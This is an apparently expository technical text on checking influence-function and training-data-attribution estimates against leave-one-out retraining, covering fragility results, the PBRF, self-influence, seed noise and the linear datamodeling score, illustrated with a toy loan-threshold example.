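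If the evaluation involves retraining, random variation affects a deletion test just as it affects refitting. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) compared language models before and after deletions of different sizes. It also compared several copies of one small model trained on identical data, and the effect of deleting a single example was within about twice the difference between those copies. Across models, deleting a whole class of examples produced a median shift of 0.477 on one measure, compared with 0.035 for a single example. Comparison with retrained copies is therefore essential when testing single deletions.

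Pairing the random seeds can reduce this noise. For each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing from each. Within each seed, all 51 models had the same starting weights and training order. That took 2,550 training runs for 50 deletions, which is realistic for a small model trained on 1,024 sequences but not for most others.

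## Retraining without one example to test claims about influence

Some explanations name the training examples responsible for a prediction. If a bank tells an applicant that the model refused them because of an earlier customer's file, it is making a causal claim. The bank can test this claim by leave-one-out retraining, which means retraining the model without that file and checking whether it still refuses the applicant.

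### The effect of one example, and a shortcut

The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on a query $z$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on all $n$ examples and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without example $i$. The effect of example $i$ on query $z$ is

$$\Delta_i(z)=L(z,\hat\theta_{-i})-L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive effect means that the model does worse on $z$ without the example, so the example was helping.

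Measuring this for every example takes $n$ rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a much cheaper estimate from statistics:

$$\Delta_i(z)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

- $\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, the gradient at example $i$, gives the change in that example's loss for a small change in each parameter. It measures how hard the example pulls on the model.
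- $H$, the Hessian, is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training data. Its inverse converts the pull into movement. Parameters move a long way in directions where the average loss hardly changes.
- $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, the gradient at the query, converts that movement into a change in the query's loss.
- $1/n$ is the share of the total weight that disappears with one example.

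The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and that training has reached it.

In a model with one parameter, the estimate can be close to the true effect of removing an example. Suppose the model predicts the same score $\theta$ for everybody, with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. Training on the seven loan applicants sets $\theta$ to their mean score, 4.57. Removing the applicant whose score is 1 raises the mean to 5.17. The loss for the applicant whose score is 9 then falls from 9.81 to 7.35, so the true effect is −2.46. The Hessian is 1, so the estimate is $(4.57-9)(4.57-1)/7$, or −2.26. With thousands of applicants, the two numbers would be almost identical.

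### Checking the estimates by retraining

To evaluate estimates of influence, researchers choose some training examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and correlate the true effects with the estimated ones. They report either the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, or the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a misclassified test image, then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not reached a minimum. Over the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between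 predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, retrained six types of network, leaving out each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations between estimated and actual influence on the test image with the highest loss. The correlations were lower for larger networks. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters.

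| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Basu and colleagues stress that weight decay matters. On the Iris flower data, removing it lowered the correlation for a tiny network from 0.97 to 0.508. But weight decay is not a dependable fix, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

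The correlation also depends on which examples are removed before retraining. For the small CNN, Basu and colleagues also tested 100 images from the 30th percentile of estimated influence, and the correlations fell sharply. Some of that drop is expected, because the estimates for these images are so close together that small errors can reorder them. A correlation over the top 40 or 100 examples is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

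On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, they took the 50 most influential images for each of two test images and retrained with each one left out in turn. All the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining itself was suspect here, because continuing to train on *all* the images for the same two extra passes lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change of that size in a leave-one-out run therefore need not come from the missing image.

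### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from the one that training would reach by continuing from the current parameters.
2. Researchers add a *damping* term to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this holds the parameters near their current values.
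3. If the original training stopped early, retraining also improves the fit to all the other examples.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

All five parts were small for logistic regression, but the first three dominated for neural networks. Those three arise because the formula describes a different change to the model, so only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense.

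Bae and colleagues call the result of that change the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model, whether or not training had finished, and $D_j$ measures how far the prediction for training example $j$ has moved from that model's prediction. The first term preserves the existing predictions, the second makes the model fit example $i$ less well, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\hat\theta$.

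They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three versions of the truth. These are the Spearman correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
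| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and none in the first column does. Deleting random examples rather than the most influential ones probably also made the correlations lower than those of Basu and colleagues.

The two papers disagree about the first of the five parts, the difference between retraining from the current parameters and retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues, who used the former as a shortcut, checked it and found a small difference, but Bae and colleagues found a large one. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures for validating the estimates.

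Most later researchers have accepted the new question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the alternative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual method, which replaces the Hessian with a damped *Gauss–Newton* matrix, an approximation that cannot have negative curvature for common losses. The paper treats the result as the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but removing the whole example is a larger change, so some error remains.

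The PBRF can still help find mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues point out, but it gives weaker support to an explanation such as "The model would have accepted you if this customer had never been on file." That is a claim about retraining, and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't establish it.

### Responsibility shared between examples

Even perfect retraining can mislead when several examples are redundant. The bank's threshold, for example, is midway between the two classes. Removing any one of the applicants at 1, 2, 3, 7 or 9 leaves the threshold at 5, so each has zero effect on every query. Removing the applicant at 4 moves the threshold to 4.5.

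Suppose a new applicant scores 4.8 and is refused. The applicant at 4 is responsible, because the bank would have granted the loan if that applicant had not been in the training data. Now suppose the training data contains a second refused applicant at 4. Removing either one leaves the threshold at 5, while removing both moves it to 4.5. Under leave-one-out retraining, no refused applicant would appear to have influenced the refusal at 4.8.

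Even without exact duplicates, the effects of removing examples one at a time can also add up to less than the effect of removing them together. With the original seven applicants, removing the one at 3 doesn't move the threshold and removing the one at 4 moves it by 0.5, but removing both moves it by 1.

The threshold also has no useful second derivative, so the influence formula can't handle it directly. It is the simplest case of a *support vector machine*, a classifier determined only by the examples nearest its boundary. Koh and Liang tested a larger one and found that the plain formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they used a smooth approximation of the loss in the formula, its estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. Smoothing fixes the derivatives, but the bank still can't tell from the estimates that two files are interchangeable.

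Ranking examples one by one and taking the top few ignores such interactions, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out. The *brittleness test* is closer to the bank's question. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the most influential examples researchers must remove to flip a prediction. For the applicant at 4.8, that takes at least one removal if there is a single file at 4, and at least two if that file has a duplicate. A method that gives both copies a score of zero might need many more removals, because nothing about a zero score puts them at the top of its list.

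Larger groups of training examples are easier to test by retraining because removing them has a larger effect, and Basu and colleagues suggest using them for ImageNet. However, their effects are harder to estimate by formula, and the straight-line approximation became much worse as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

### When every training example is also a query

Researchers sometimes fill in a complete table of effects, with every training example as both cause and query. The diagonal then holds the effect of each example on itself, or *self-influence*. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use it to define memorisation:

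$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i]$$

The probabilities allow for randomness in training. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it has seen the label.

The effects of training examples on their own predictions, which lie on the diagonal of the table, can far outweigh all the others. This happens with the classifier that copies the decision for the nearest applicant on file, when the file includes the eighth applicant, refused at 8.2. Only two of the 64 effects in the table are not zero, those of the applicants at 8.2 and 9 on themselves. Every applicant on file is their own nearest neighbour, so removing anybody else can't change their prediction. Applicants on file can still influence predictions for others. For example, the classifier would refuse a new applicant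 at 8.1 only because of the one at 8.2.

Deleting the diagonal from the table doesn't help here, since the remaining entries are all zero. The evaluator has to compare a model trained without the query to one trained without both the query and the suspected cause. When the applicant at 9 is held out, the classifier refuses them the loan because of the applicant at 8.2. When both are held out, it grants the loan. A full table of these comparisons requires training 36 models for eight applicants and about half a million for 1,000.

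Feldman and Zhang found a way to estimate effects with fewer training runs. Direct leave-one-out on 50,000 images would take millions of runs for a standard error below 0.1. They instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% subset of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the roughly 2,800 networks trained on it with the 1,200 that were not. The same networks yield every entry in the table. These networks could also be used for the version with held-out queries, since of the 1,200 not trained on a given query, about 840 were trained on any particular other image and 360 were not.

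The results show that a complete table would be lopsided. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25, but Feldman and Zhang found only 1,015 same-class pairs of training and test images in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15.

When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images in those pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Effects above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. Such similar images can therefore distort the measurement, making a training image seem to have little influence if its match is in the training set and a great deal if its match is in the test set.

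Retraining only the last layer of the network made each run 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. Most of the memorisation was already in the earlier layers, which had been trained on all the data. Refitting only part of a model therefore doesn't really leave the example out, because the rest of the model was still trained on it.

#### Self-influence in other queries' rankings

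Removing a query's effect on itself does not remove self-influence from the ranking. If $\phi(z)=H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, the influence formula becomes

$$\Delta_i(z)\approx\frac1n\,\lVert\phi(z)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert\,\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z_i)\big)$$

The effect of example $i$ on itself is $\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert^2/n$. An example with a large effect on itself therefore tends to rank higher for every other query, even when it has little in common with that query.

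Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the query's predicted class, using 500 held-out test queries in each of ten repetitions. Averaged over their experiments, influence functions passed 37% of the time, while the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores their length, passed 99.6% of the time. Influence functions kept returning the same few training examples, those with unusually large gradients, for queries of all classes. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that random choice would pass $1/C$ of the time with $C$ equally common classes.

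This test measures how plausible an explanation looks. Training images from other classes can also affect a prediction, and in one of Koh and Liang's experiments some of the images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. A method that always returned examples from the query's class would pass the test even if retraining without them had no effect on the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues present the test as a minimum requirement for explanations that show similar cases, which is a fair use of it.

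Self-influence is useful for finding suspicious records. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and checked the emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) applies the same idea to mislabelled digits.

### How training noise hides a single example

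The variation between random seeds can be far larger than the effect of one example. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance in a model's output due to seeds with the variance due to which random half of a dataset was used. The median ratio of seed variance to data variance across queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

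For the image classifier, then, the seed mattered more than which 25,000 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. If the effects of single images add up, a rough calculation shows that exchanging random halves changes the output about $\sqrt{50{,}000}/2\approx112$ times as much as a typical image does. The seed noise is $\sqrt{3.43}$ times larger than that, or about 207 times the typical effect. To reduce the standard error to the size of that effect, an evaluator would need about 86,000 models trained with the image and as many without it. The same calculation for GPT-2, which had 4,656 passages of training text, gives about 900 of each.

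Unusual examples can have much larger effects than typical ones, so some claims about single examples are testable. But an evaluator who retrains once without each of 40 random images is probably correlating the influence estimates with noise.

### Testing random subsets instead

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the tiny effects of single deletions. The evaluator draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, trains models on each, and records their average output $\bar f(z,S_m)$ for the query. The attribution method has given each training example a score $\tau_i(z)$, and the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores:

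$$g(z,S_m)=\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(z)$$

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ average outputs, averaged over queries. The set-up in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) is typical, with 100 models trained on random halves of the data for image classification and 64 for image generators.

Noise still lowers the score, but by a predictable amount. Vary and colleagues show that, for Pearson correlation, training with $R$ seeds per subset turns a true correlation $\rho$ into

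$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. Scores from papers with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable without a correction. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate $\lambda$ and correct for it, and this reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

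LDS and leave-one-out retraining can disagree without either being wrong. If the eight applicants on file include two copies of the one at 4, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But a random half of the eight that includes one copy will lack the other four times out of seven, and removing the only copy from such a half usually moves the threshold. A method that credits both copies would therefore predict the results of training on these subsets better than the exact leave-one-out effects do. That credit also seems more sensible than a zero for explaining the refusal at 4.8. However, LDS describes models trained on half the data, not the model that made the decision.

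A sum of scores also can't represent every interaction between training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that quite different patterns of group effects can produce the same individual scores, and so the same predictions. *GRASP* (2026), which introduces a method for attributing a model's behaviour to its pretraining data, calls additive prediction brittle when the data contain duplicates and clusters, and adds a term for interactions.

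### Language models

Retraining is practical only for small models. In the GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 124 million parameters on 400 random halves of the text, with 20 seeds each, for a total of 8,000 runs. Influence estimates averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds per subset. Noise explains little of the shortfall, since a perfect method could have scored about 0.96. The estimates therefore contain information about which texts matter, but they leave most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment tested only the effect of the fine-tuning text.

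Leave-one-out retraining isn't feasible for the pretraining of a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) instead uses the damped Gauss–Newton approximation to estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining. Its estimates can suggest which documents to examine, but they can't confirm that removing one of those documents from training would have changed an answer.

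Other researchers use labels instead of retraining. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) rejects LDS for image generators, partly because training so many models would take too much computation and partly because the paper is about which training images support a particular feature of a picture, such as its style. It checks whether the images a method selects share that feature. Like Hanawa and colleagues' class test, this can show that the selected images are relevant, but an image can share a picture's style without having affected it.
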